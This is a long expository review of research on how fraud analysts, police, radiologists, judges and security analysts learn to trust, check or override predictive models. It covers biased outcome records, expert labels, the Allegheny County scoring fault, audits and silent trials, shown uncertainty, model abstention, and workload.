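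Once she stops trusting the model, she pursues the leads she finds suspicious herself. She learns the truth about each one, whether or not the model flagged it, so the evidence is fairer and on average favours the better model. Her trust in the model rises until she follows it again, and then the false alarms lower it. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever.

### When the doubt never ends

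Whether it does depends on the base rate. While she follows the better model, the average change per lead in the logarithm of her odds is:

p × 0.9 × ln(1.5) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × ln(1/3)

where p is the share of leads that are real. The first part comes from frauds found and the second from false alarms. The total is positive only when p is above about 23%. Above that, she eventually learns that the model is better. At or below it, she never settles the question, as long as her bar still makes it right to follow the better model and overrule the worse one.

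A worse model can mislead her in the opposite way when real leads are common. With its accuracy rates of 60% and 70% in the formula, the average change is positive when p is above about 58%. Most of the leads she pursues on its advice are then real because most leads are real, and she doesn't see the frauds it dismisses. A lucky start can convince her permanently that the model is better. If p is below about 58%, she eventually learns that it is worse.

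Investigative targets are usually rare, so the more likely failure is that the analyst never stops doubting the model. An analyst who keeps overriding a good model may therefore have no prejudice against it. De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a prejudiced expert, who gives extra weight to the model's mistakes. In the fraud example, if the analyst counts each mistake as more than about 2.25 mistakes, she eventually rejects the better model permanently.

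These results depend heavily on the assumption that she ignores every case she doesn't pursue. She could learn something from those cases even without knowing how they turned out. The better model would flag about 180 leads in 1,000 and the worse one about 330, so she could soon guess which she had from the number of flags alone. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that an expert who takes full account of such information always learns the truth eventually. In the fraud example, she would need to give the unpursued cases only a little over a third of their proper weight to do so.

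An analyst could not easily do this at work. She would need to know how many flags to expect from a good model and from a bad one, but real models can be good or bad in many ways. The theory is also too optimistic in assuming that investigating a case always reveals the truth, because it often doesn't.

### What is missing from the record

An organisation can keep a much better record than one analyst's memory, but its files may have the same gaps. Suppose the analyst distrusts the better model and pursues a lead it flags only if she also finds it suspicious. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she pursues 81 of its 180 flags, and 63 of those turn out to be frauds. In the files, the model's flags therefore appear to be right 78% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The 99 flags she overruled include 27 frauds, or 27%. That is more than twice her bar, so she should have pursued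 them all, but she couldn't learn this from the files because they don't record which of the overruled flags were frauds.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead people who have complete records. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who worked on such models in five countries. One, at a regional police department, had built a model to predict car accidents. It seemed almost 100% accurate because hardly any of its 40 million records involved a crash, but only 20% of its warnings were right. He thought people understood only a figure such as a one in five chance of an accident at a given place tomorrow.

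The same modeller was trying to predict where human trafficking took place. The police had very few reports of it until someone in intelligence received a tip and looked into car washes, which the police had barely investigated before. Once the data included the new cases, the model began to rate car washes as very high risk, and the modeller said they had "produced models that tell us where car washes are".

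Officers who tested this model by acting on its predictions would probably think it worked. They would search more car washes, find some more trafficking, and add those cases to the data. Many of the predictions could be true, because forced labour at car washes is a real problem. But these successful searches would not show whether trafficking was rare or common on farms, in nail salons or in private homes.

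Sometimes the recorded outcome isn't quite what the model is supposed to predict. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that his team left race out of its model of reoffending because the data recorded convictions rather than offences. If the police and courts are more likely to arrest and convict people of one race, a model can predict convictions accurately and still be wrong about who offends. Checking the model against later convictions would make its biased predictions look correct.

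The people who supply the outcomes may also have reasons to distort them. At one tax agency, the auditors who used a model's predictions also recorded the frauds that would be used to train later models. A manager worried that an auditor who found a first sign of fraud might wait for more to accumulate before reporting it. Until then, the case would be a false negative in the record.

A model's record can also go out of date. The head of a predictive policing project in a large city said that when patrols followed the model's predictions, crime moved elsewhere and the model's accuracy fell sharply within four weeks. His team began updating the model every two or three weeks, so any record of its accuracy soon applied to an old version.

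### Labels that are expert opinions

In some fields, the "correct answer" for a case is only what an expert said about it. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching managers evaluate five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them.

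One tool estimated a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by finding the closest match in an atlas of standard images, but different hospitals use different atlases and methods. The same X-ray may get different readings from two radiologists, or from one radiologist on different occasions, and no further test can establish which reading is right. When these readings are used as labels, a model's score measures how well it agrees with the radiologists who made them. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a model that was always right would score 90%, lower than a model that matched every label, including the wrong ones.

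Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists deal with this uncertainty through practical skills that the labels don't capture. When a mammogram is unclear, for example, professional standards suggest more imaging, a biopsy or a look at the patient's long-term records. The mammogram tool used a single image. The managers came to see this gap between the labels and how experts work as a reason for the tools' disappointing results. There may be other reasons, since different patients or scanners can also make a tool do worse in a new hospital.

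Investigators should ask where a model's labels came from before they read its accuracy figures. A label such as "suspicious", "high risk" or "linked" may record an earlier colleague's opinion. If so, the model's predictions may usually match a new analyst's judgment only because she and that colleague had the same training.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to see whether professionals follow wrong predictions. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a risk score for calls to its child welfare hotline. For each child in a case, one model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another estimated the chance of a further call. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the case, on a scale from 1 to 20. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the call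 worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so an event in a family's history could be missing from the model's inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

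The workers had heard the caller's account, which the model hadn't used, and they could look up the family in the county's records. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), those records contained the correct child welfare history. The fault had therefore affected the score but not the information staff could use to check it. If the screen had shown only the score and the features behind it, those features would have included the same false zeros.

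The workers may have overridden faulty scores without noticing that they were faulty. If they gave the call and the records as much weight as they always did, they would have departed from any score that didn't fit that evidence. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the fault was seldom a severe test. "Wrong" here means different from the corrected score, so a worker who overrode a wrong score made the decision that the corrected score would have supported, which may not have been best for the child.

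The fault was found only some time after the county introduced the tool. Staff made reasonable decisions about individual families during that period, but those decisions did not quickly reveal the problem with the model. An override usually shows only that one person disagreed with one prediction. To find the fault, someone would have to collect the overrides and look for a pattern, such as an unusual number of families whose history appeared as zero.

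### Audits, silent trials and practice

The most direct way to fill the gaps in a record is to investigate some cases that nobody would otherwise pursue. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that an expert who always learns the truth, whether or not she acts, will eventually find out which type of model she has. An agency can't pursue every case, but it can pursue a random sample. Medical researchers do something similar when they can't give every patient an invasive test. PcMED Project's *Verification bias* describes giving the test to a random sample of the patients with negative results.

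In the fraud example, the better model dismisses 820 of 1,000 leads, including 10 real frauds, and the worse one dismisses 670, including 40 real frauds. An audit of 100 randomly chosen dismissals would find about one fraud for the better model and six for the worse one, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Auditing the flags that the analyst overruled takes even less work. If she has overruled 99 flags from the better model, a random 20 of them will contain about five frauds, so she would soon learn that she had been overruling correct flags.

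A purely random audit is unlikely to find any errors when they are very rare. The version of Zhan and colleagues' linkage model that missed 39 links left about 581,000 pairs unflagged, so a random sample of 1,000 of those pairs would have only a 6% chance of containing a missed link. An agency would do better to sample more heavily from pairs that scored just below the cut-off, and to record each pair's chance of selection so that it can correct for the uneven sampling later. The audit also has to be fair to the people in it. A police force can't search random homes to measure its false negatives, although a tax authority can examine random returns with little burden on taxpayers.

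In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current cases, but staff don't see them until they have decided. The Norwegian hospital did almost this, because the developers could show clinicians a prediction only after the treatment decision, to protect the infants. A silent trial records what experts decide without the model, which most measures of reliance require, and tests the model on local cases. The failures that Lebovitz and colleagues observed are a good reason to run a silent trial before buying a tool. However, the outcome remains unknown in every case that staff decide not to pursue, so the trial also needs an audit. It also can't show how staff will behave once they see the predictions.

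By practising on old cases with known answers, an expert could see the model's correct dismissals and misses as well as its hits and false alarms. In the fraud example, an analyst who learned the truth about every lead would need about 23 cases on average to go from 50% to 95% sure that the better model was better. Real practice would take longer, because she wouldn't know in advance how accurate a good or bad model should be. She would also need enough cases of each kind to learn where the model fails, such as on offences with sparse records.

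An agency would have to choose these practice cases carefully. If half of them are frauds, but only one in ten of the analyst's usual cases is, she will learn to expect far too many correct alerts unless her trainers tell her about the difference. Police forces also know the answers mainly for solved crimes, which may not be typical. None of these studies gave investigators such practice and then measured their decisions, so the argument for it rests mostly on the theory.

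## How the expert's own judgement and the model's stated confidence affect acceptance

An expert has often formed a view of the case before seeing the model's prediction. She can act with more confidence if the two agree, but if they differ, she has to decide which to trust. She might also consider the model's stated confidence. Researchers have tested how well police officers, radiologists and judges handle such disagreements, and whether it helps to show the model's uncertainty or to withhold its advice in some cases.

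### Police officers and a predicted escape route

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers an online survey about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case the offenders had fled, and the officer had to choose between two places to intercept them. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

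The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation fitted police intuition and whether it came with an explanation. They had learned from interviews, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always flee by motorway in fast cars, so the place near the motorway was the intuitive choice. Each explanation was a single sentence. The explanation for the less intuitive place was that suspects could not then escape into the neighbouring town.

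About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one case, giving 294 responses. Respondents rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Average trust (number of responses) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation against police intuition | 4.73 (72) | 4.98 (90) |
| Recommendation in line with police intuition | 5.26 (56) | 5.25 (76) |

Agreement with intuition raised trust by 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), about a third of a standard deviation. Explanations had no detectable effect (0.13 points, interval −0.13 to 0.40).

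In the study by Selten and colleagues, even unintuitive recommendations scored nearly 5 out of 7 for trust, so their conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought is too strong. They also conclude that prior knowledge matters far more than explanations, but the interval for explanations includes effects as large as the one they found for agreement. Explanations may have helped a little with unintuitive recommendations, where officers would need them most. The test for this was not significant (p = 0.42), but with groups of this size it could easily have missed a real difference.

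The abstract says that officers also followed advice that matched their judgement, but the paper doesn't directly compare how often they followed intuitive and unintuitive advice. It only relates following advice to trust. In one of its fitted models, an officer with no trust follows the recommendation 34% of the time, and one with complete trust 69% of the time. In the same model, the difference in trust between unintuitive and intuitive advice would raise the rate only from 57% to 59%. Agreement may also have affected officers' choices other than through trust, so the real difference could be much larger.

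The researchers also didn't ask each officer for a first choice before showing the recommendation. They relied on what police officers in general find intuitive. Officers rated the intuitive recommendations as closer to their own judgement, but the ratings overlapped a lot. In a random pair of responses, one of each kind, the intuitive recommendation would have the higher rating only about two times in three. The study therefore probably counted some officers as disagreeing with the AI when they agreed with it, which would make the effect of agreement look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the officers who saw intuitive advice without an explanation reported more trust in technology generally, which may account for some of the gap in that column.

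Selten and colleagues describe the officers' behaviour as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But neither place was the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers were wrong to trust one recommendation more than the other, and an unbiased person might have done the same.

### What a rational expert would do

Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine an expert's evidence with a model's. Each piece of evidence has a factor, which is how many times likelier that evidence is if the case is real than if it isn't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent:

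odds after = odds before × expert's factor × model's factor

Suppose that 10% of cases are real, so the odds that a case is real are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the evidence. The expert's evidence is three times as likely if the case is real as if it isn't, and the model's is six times as likely. The last row shows the result if the expert's evidence is instead three times as likely when the case isn't real.

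| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the case is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 10% |
| Expert's evidence for | 3/9 | 25% |
| Model's evidence for | 6/9 | 40% |
| Both for | 18/9 | 67% |
| Model's for, expert's against | 2/9 | 18% |

A rational expert is therefore much more likely to believe a flag when it fits her own judgement. She would be biased only if she gave the model's evidence less weight because she disliked its conclusion. The flag should multiply her odds by six either way, which takes her from 25% to 67% if her own evidence agrees with the flag and from 3.6% to 18% if it doesn't. If she moved only from 3.6% to 7%, she would be treating a factor of six as a factor of two. To detect this bias, researchers need her estimate before she sees the flag and a good measure of how informative the flag is.

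Whether she should act on an 18% chance depends on the action. If the threshold for opening an inquiry is 5%, as in the invented example where a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless check, she should open one even though she is probably right that there is nothing to find.

The calculation goes wrong if both pieces of evidence come from the same facts, such as the distance between two burglaries. The correct rule replaces her factor with whatever her evidence adds once the model's is known:

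odds after = odds before × model's factor × expert's factor given the model's evidence

If the model has already used everything she noticed, the last factor is 1 and the probability is 40%. Multiplying three by six would give 67%, but that counts the evidence they share twice. If some of her evidence is new and the last factor is 1.5, the probability is 50%.

The expert may also know something that changes what the model's evidence means. Suppose a model flags a card payment mainly because it came from abroad, but the customer told the bank last week that she would be travelling. Foreign payments may generally be a good sign of fraud, but not when the customer has announced a trip. The factor of six is an average over all payments with that score and doesn't apply to this one. The analyst should therefore ignore it, which brings the probability back to about 10% if nothing else about the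 payment is suspicious.

This second kind of knowledge is the best reason to override a model. But an expert can nearly always find something about a case that the model didn't consider, and most such details don't matter.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professionals combine their own judgement with a model's predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists to read old chest X-rays, some with no other information, some with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI had not used the clinical history. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 324 X-rays. It analyses a part of the experiment in which 159 radiologists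 each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions.

In one study, an AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. Those predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves, but led those who were confident to make worse diagnoses.

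Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. The researchers prove that the first error alone can't do harm, because a person who gives good advice too little weight still gains something from it. The second error means counting the shared information twice, which can leave a person worse off than if they had never seen the advice.

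This can happen in the example above if the model has already used all of the expert's evidence, so that the true probability is 40%. On her own, she would have said 25%. With the model, she multiplies the factors and says 67%, which is further from the truth. If she acts only when she thinks the probability is above 50%, the prediction leads her to act when she would otherwise have correctly held off. The error is much smaller when the model is confident. If its factor were 900 instead of six, the true probability would be 99.0% and she would say 99.7%. This may partly explain why the radiologists did worse mainly when the AI was unsure.

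The two errors, underweighting the model's evidence and overlooking its overlap with the expert's own, can partly cancel out. If she gave the model's evidence half its proper weight in log-odds, she would arrive at about 45%, close to the correct 40%. Training her to trust the model more, without teaching her about the overlap, would make her estimate worse.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. They use the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct diagnosis, because no definitive test exists for most of the conditions.

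Radiologists may also accept more of a tool's findings as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to believe the AI, or stopped checking it as carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it would take many wrong diagnoses to change it noticeably.

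The radiologists also differed in how often they accepted the AI's findings, with some rejecting half of the clots it reported and others accepting nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some radiologists must have relied on the tool too much or too little.

### Whether overrides help

A skilled expert can still be wrong most of the times she overrides a model. Suppose a model is right in 85% of yes-or-no cases, an investigator is right in 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about a third of cases. If she overrides the model every time they disagree, about 65% of her overrides will be mistakes. Before overriding, she needs a specific reason to think the model is wrong in that case.

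Most bail judges don't seem to have good reasons for overriding an algorithm, or don't use them well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than picking the same number of cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

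The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues developed new statistical methods to deal with this, and their conclusions depend on those methods. If the conclusions are right, a court would do better to let only the best judges override the algorithm than to let every judge do so. But the court would first have to identify the best judges, and a judge who makes only a few overrides a year could look skilled or incompetent by luck.

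*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews field studies showing that experts' discretion can benefit some people and harm others. In Allegheny County, child welfare workers' judgement reduced the gap between Black and white children's rates of referral for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. Albright finds signs that a lenient recommendation protects judges from blame, which may give them another motive for accepting it.

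The child welfare workers and the judges both had information that their algorithms lacked, so extra information isn't enough to make overrides fair. It can still help, as it probably did when the Allegheny workers resisted faulty scores. Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions with students at Georgia State University plausibly drew on knowledge the algorithm lacked.

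Experts sometimes override a model for reasons other than accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to offend again and still think he deserves a shorter sentence because of his age. If he does reoffend, researchers who score her decision only by that outcome will count it as a mistake. An agency that wants to learn from its overrides therefore has to ask experts whether they disagreed with the prediction or with the decision it was supposed to justify.

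### Showing how sure the model is

British investigators have asked for tools that flag their uncertain predictions. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such information helps. The study asked 201 online participants to identify plants and animals in 32 pictures by choosing from six labels. Participants first chose alone, then saw the AI's ranking of the labels and chose again. About half also saw the probability of each label, as a number and a coloured bar.

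Participants were right 36% of the time on their own, 52% when they saw the AI's ranking of labels, and 57% when they also saw its probabilities. Always picking the AI's first label would have scored 59%, so the probabilities may have helped mainly by leading people to pick that label more often. Scores also varied less among those who saw the probabilities, as expected if more of them were picking the first label.

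The probabilities did not make participants significantly more confident, so their confidence ended up closer to their accuracy. People who said they knew more about the subject became less confident when they saw the probabilities, which the researchers considered appropriate. But participants rated their knowledge of plants at only 2 out of 6 on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

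The radiologists in Agarwal's study also saw probabilities, and they still did worse when the AI was unsure. A perfectly calibrated probability of 40% can still mislead an expert who adjusts it for evidence the model already used. The expert would also need to know which facts the model used, and even a simple list of features could show her that.

### A score that depends on the choice of model

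A single probability also doesn't show how much it depends on how the model was built. Two models with the same overall accuracy can give the same person quite different scores. Lee and colleagues used this in an experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers trained one model on a single year of past applications and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 87% and 88% in one test, but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants.

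For each applicant, the officers saw a score from a randomly chosen model. They did not know which model produced the score and were not shown its uncertainty. So despite its title, the paper tests whether arbitrary differences between scores sway experts, rather than how experts respond when they are shown a model's uncertainty.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown on the screen and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But one point is about a quarter of the admission rate, so the experiment can't rule out an effect that an applicant would care about.

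The researchers also argue that the effect did not grow as the two scores moved further apart. Their breakdown mistakenly reverses the sign of each difference for applicants whom the first model rated higher. The table below corrects the signs and combines both groups of applicants, but leaves out 55 applicants whose scores were more than six points apart.

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score |
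|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% |

When the scores were three points apart, applicants were more than twice as likely to get in if the officers saw the higher one, but when the scores were five points apart, they were far less likely to. Chance wouldn't usually produce differences this large, but it is hard to see why officers would go along with the score when the gap was three points and against it when the gap was five. The researchers' broader conclusion that the effect doesn't rise steadily with the gap still holds after the correction.

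The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have understood that small differences in score mean little. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and the officers also had recommendation letters that neither model had used. An investigator whose manager expects her to act on every score above a threshold could behave very differently.

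The experiment also shows why agreement between experts and a model is weak evidence that the experts accepted its predictions. The university admitted many more applicants with high scores than with low ones, and Lee and colleagues infer from this that the scores influenced the decisions. But the models had learned from the university's past decisions and used many of the same facts the officers read, so the officers' choices would have matched the scores quite well even if nobody had looked at the scores.

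### When the model gives no advice

Developers can also program a model to abstain from giving advice on some cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects whether people accept the advice they do get. Their 455 online participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds.

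One group received the AI's advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it predicted that this would help, and on two decisions they saw the message "No advice available." The researchers counted how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
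|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated themselves as most expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention had a significantly more positive effect on self-rated experts than on everyone else (p = 0.016). The small fall among the others was not significant on its own.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience with the AI's advice rather than made them keener on it. Early in the experiment, about six in ten of them in each group accepted the AI's correction when their first choice was poor. Later, 67% did so in the group with abstention, compared with 41% in the group that received constant advice. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

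Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, because self-rated experts in the abstention group found the tasks less demanding. But in their analysis, lower effort accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. They also assumed that any other effect of abstention was the same for experts and non-experts, so they can't rule out other reasons for the experts' behaviour.

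One such reason could be the advice the comparison group received. Where the AI abstained for one group, it told the comparison group to choose one of the two good options, even if the participant had already chosen the other. People who think they know a subject may find this irritating. The researchers found no sign that self-rated experts who faced more disagreement from the AI accepted less advice later, but the group was small.

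Real experts may react differently. The "experts" were the 25% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, and their actual accuracy did not predict how abstention affected them. The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could not lead anyone to a poor choice. If a model is sometimes wrong, an investigator who accepts more of its advice may also accept more mistakes.

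The AI abstained at random, whereas a useful tool would abstain when its predictions were likely to do more harm than good. Abstaining selectively might have helped the radiologists in Agarwal's study, who did worse when they saw uncertain predictions. But the rule for abstaining would have to consider how much harm each kind of error does. A 40% chance of fraud is uncertain, but it is far above the 5% threshold for opening an inquiry. If the tool withheld that prediction, the investigator could miss a case worth checking, and might even take the lack of an alert as a sign that the payment was safe.

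Developers could instead withhold predictions that hardly change the odds, since an expert who combines evidence correctly would lose almost nothing without them. The screen would have to show that the model had found nothing useful either way, so that the expert didn't mistake a withheld prediction for a low risk. Testing this rule would require investigators, cases with known answers, and enough wrong predictions to show whether the investigators were accepting more of the correct predictions.

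## How workload and time pressure change checking

An expert may know how to check a prediction and interpret the result, but have forty more cases waiting. Checking takes time away from those cases, so she has to decide which predictions are worth checking.

### What a check is worth

Let q be the chance that a prediction is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if:

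q × d × L > c

Suppose a model clears a payment, and 8% of such clearances are wrong. A 20-minute check would catch 75% of these errors, and each one caught saves £500, so the check is worth 0.08 × 0.75 × £500 = £30 on average. If an hour of the analyst's time is worth £60, the check costs £20 and she should do it. If a backlog of other urgent cases doubles the value of her time, the check costs £40 and she should skip it, even though the model is no more accurate than before.

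During a backlog, shortening checks is often better than skipping them. If a five-minute check would find 30% of the errors, it is worth £12. It costs £5 in a normal week and £10 in a backlog, so it is worth doing in both, although in a normal week the full check gains more than the short one.

The rule assumes that the analyst never rejects a correct prediction after checking it. If she wrongly rejected 2% of the correct clearances, at £500 each, the full check would lose about £9 and its value would fall to £21, barely enough to justify it in a normal week. She also has to estimate q from experience. A full check finds an error 6% of the time, so she has nearly a three in ten chance of finding none in 20 checks. If she concluded that only 4% of clearances were wrong, a check would seem worth £15, and she would stop checking even when she had time.

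Checking a prediction can be upsetting as well as slow. The investigators and analysts in the British studies hoped that a tool would spare them some distressing material, and reading a victim's account of a rape can burden an investigator far more than the 20 minutes it takes. This distress is a good reason to want a tool that reduces the number of files she must read, but it also discourages her from checking the tool. If she would give up £15 to avoid opening the file, the £20 check costs her the equivalent of £35. An agency could reduce the distress by letting her compare dates, places and recorded behaviours before she opens the full statement.

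### When a prediction adds to the effort

A model bought to relieve overworked staff can give them more to think about. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, analyse this mathematically using rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how much information to take in and stop when more isn't worth the effort. They assume that the machine provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information, and that taking it in requires no mental effort. They prove that the machine always improves overall accuracy but can make some errors, such as false positives, more common. It can also increase mental effort, and does so when the person is already most stretched, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

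An invented example shows how information that takes no effort to get can create work. Of 1,000 payments, 150 are fraudulent. A model detects a warning sign that appears in all the frauds and in 150 honest payments, and only the analyst can tell the two groups apart. She considers both kinds of error equally bad. In the standard version of the theory, she investigates until she reaches a certain level of confidence, and doesn't investigate at all if she is already that confident. The level is lower when her attention is harder to spare. Suppose it is 80% when she is stretched and 95% when she has time. The table measures effort in bits of uncertainty removed, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

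| | Stretched, alone | Stretched, with model | Has time, alone | Has time, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 850 | 940 | 950 | 985 |
| Frauds missed | 150 | 30 | 44 | 7.5 |
| Honest payments declined | 0 | 30 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Effort (bits) | 0 | 83 | 323 | 214 |

When the analyst is short of time and has no model, she approves every payment without investigating, because she is 85% sure that each one is honest. The model clears 700 payments and leaves 300 with an even chance of fraud, which are worth investigating even when she is busy. She does more work and catches 120 frauds, but she also declines 30 honest payments that she would have approved without the model. When she has time, she investigates with or without the model, and using it reduces her effort by about a third.

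The extra effort produces 90 more correct decisions, so it isn't a reason to reject the model, but it is a reason to doubt that the model will save time. The guarantee of better accuracy also assumes that the information is never wrong and that the person uses it perfectly. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment made worse diagnoses when they saw uncertain predictions. Real alerts also take time to open and read before anyone investigates them.

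### Alert fatigue

Security operations centres monitor an organisation's computer networks for attacks and usually receive more alerts than they can investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share of alerts they leave undecided, and the fall in their accuracy during a shift. By this definition, a centre has alert fatigue when any of the three exceeds the level it is willing to tolerate. But a team with 1,000 alerts and time for 400 will leave 600 undecided even if nobody is tired. Only the fall in accuracy comes close to measuring fatigue in the ordinary sense.

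Some of the most detailed measurements come from medicine, though they are old. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and the typical clinician accepted about one in five.

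Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. At that rate, a clinician who gets two more reminders per visit than a colleague accepts about half as large a share of them. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. Acceptance also did not decline as clinicians got used to new reminders, although the researchers could test this for only six reminders.

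A part-time doctor with few visits a year may still be rushed all day, so these results don't show that being busy is harmless. Low acceptance may also partly cause the repeats, since a reminder that a clinician ignores may come back at the next visit. The researchers did not judge whether each reminder was appropriate, so an unknown number of the overrides were correct.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by patients, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff did more than ignore alerts: they deliberately disabled the alarms or avoided using them.

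### Decisions under a time limit

Professionals under time pressure can make good decisions without being able to justify them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a security operations centre 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own network, deciding whether each was a real threat and explaining why. The alerts came from the centre's standard rules rather than a machine learning model.

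They made the right decision in 60 of 72 instances, or 83%, but also gave a correct explanation in fewer than a third. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. (A footnote describes one of those four as a true alarm. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 75%.)

Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's own database. In the rule for checking, d was low because the analysts often failed to find the evidence that would have settled a case in the roughly five minutes they had. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided the correct decisions, but some analysts may instead have understood a case and written a poor explanation because they were short of time. The study had no untimed group for comparison. The time limit can't explain all the poor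 performance, though, because one of the three weakest performers finished in 18 minutes.

Analysts may deliberately switch to intuition. For *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness*, Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025) interviewed 12 analysts from five centres and found that they alternated between careful and automatic handling to manage demanding work. This is sensible if they reserve careful handling for the alerts where checking is most useful, but interviews can't establish whether they do.

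In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. Their estimates were more accurate with the AI, and they relied on it significantly more when time was short. Pathologists with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on it less.

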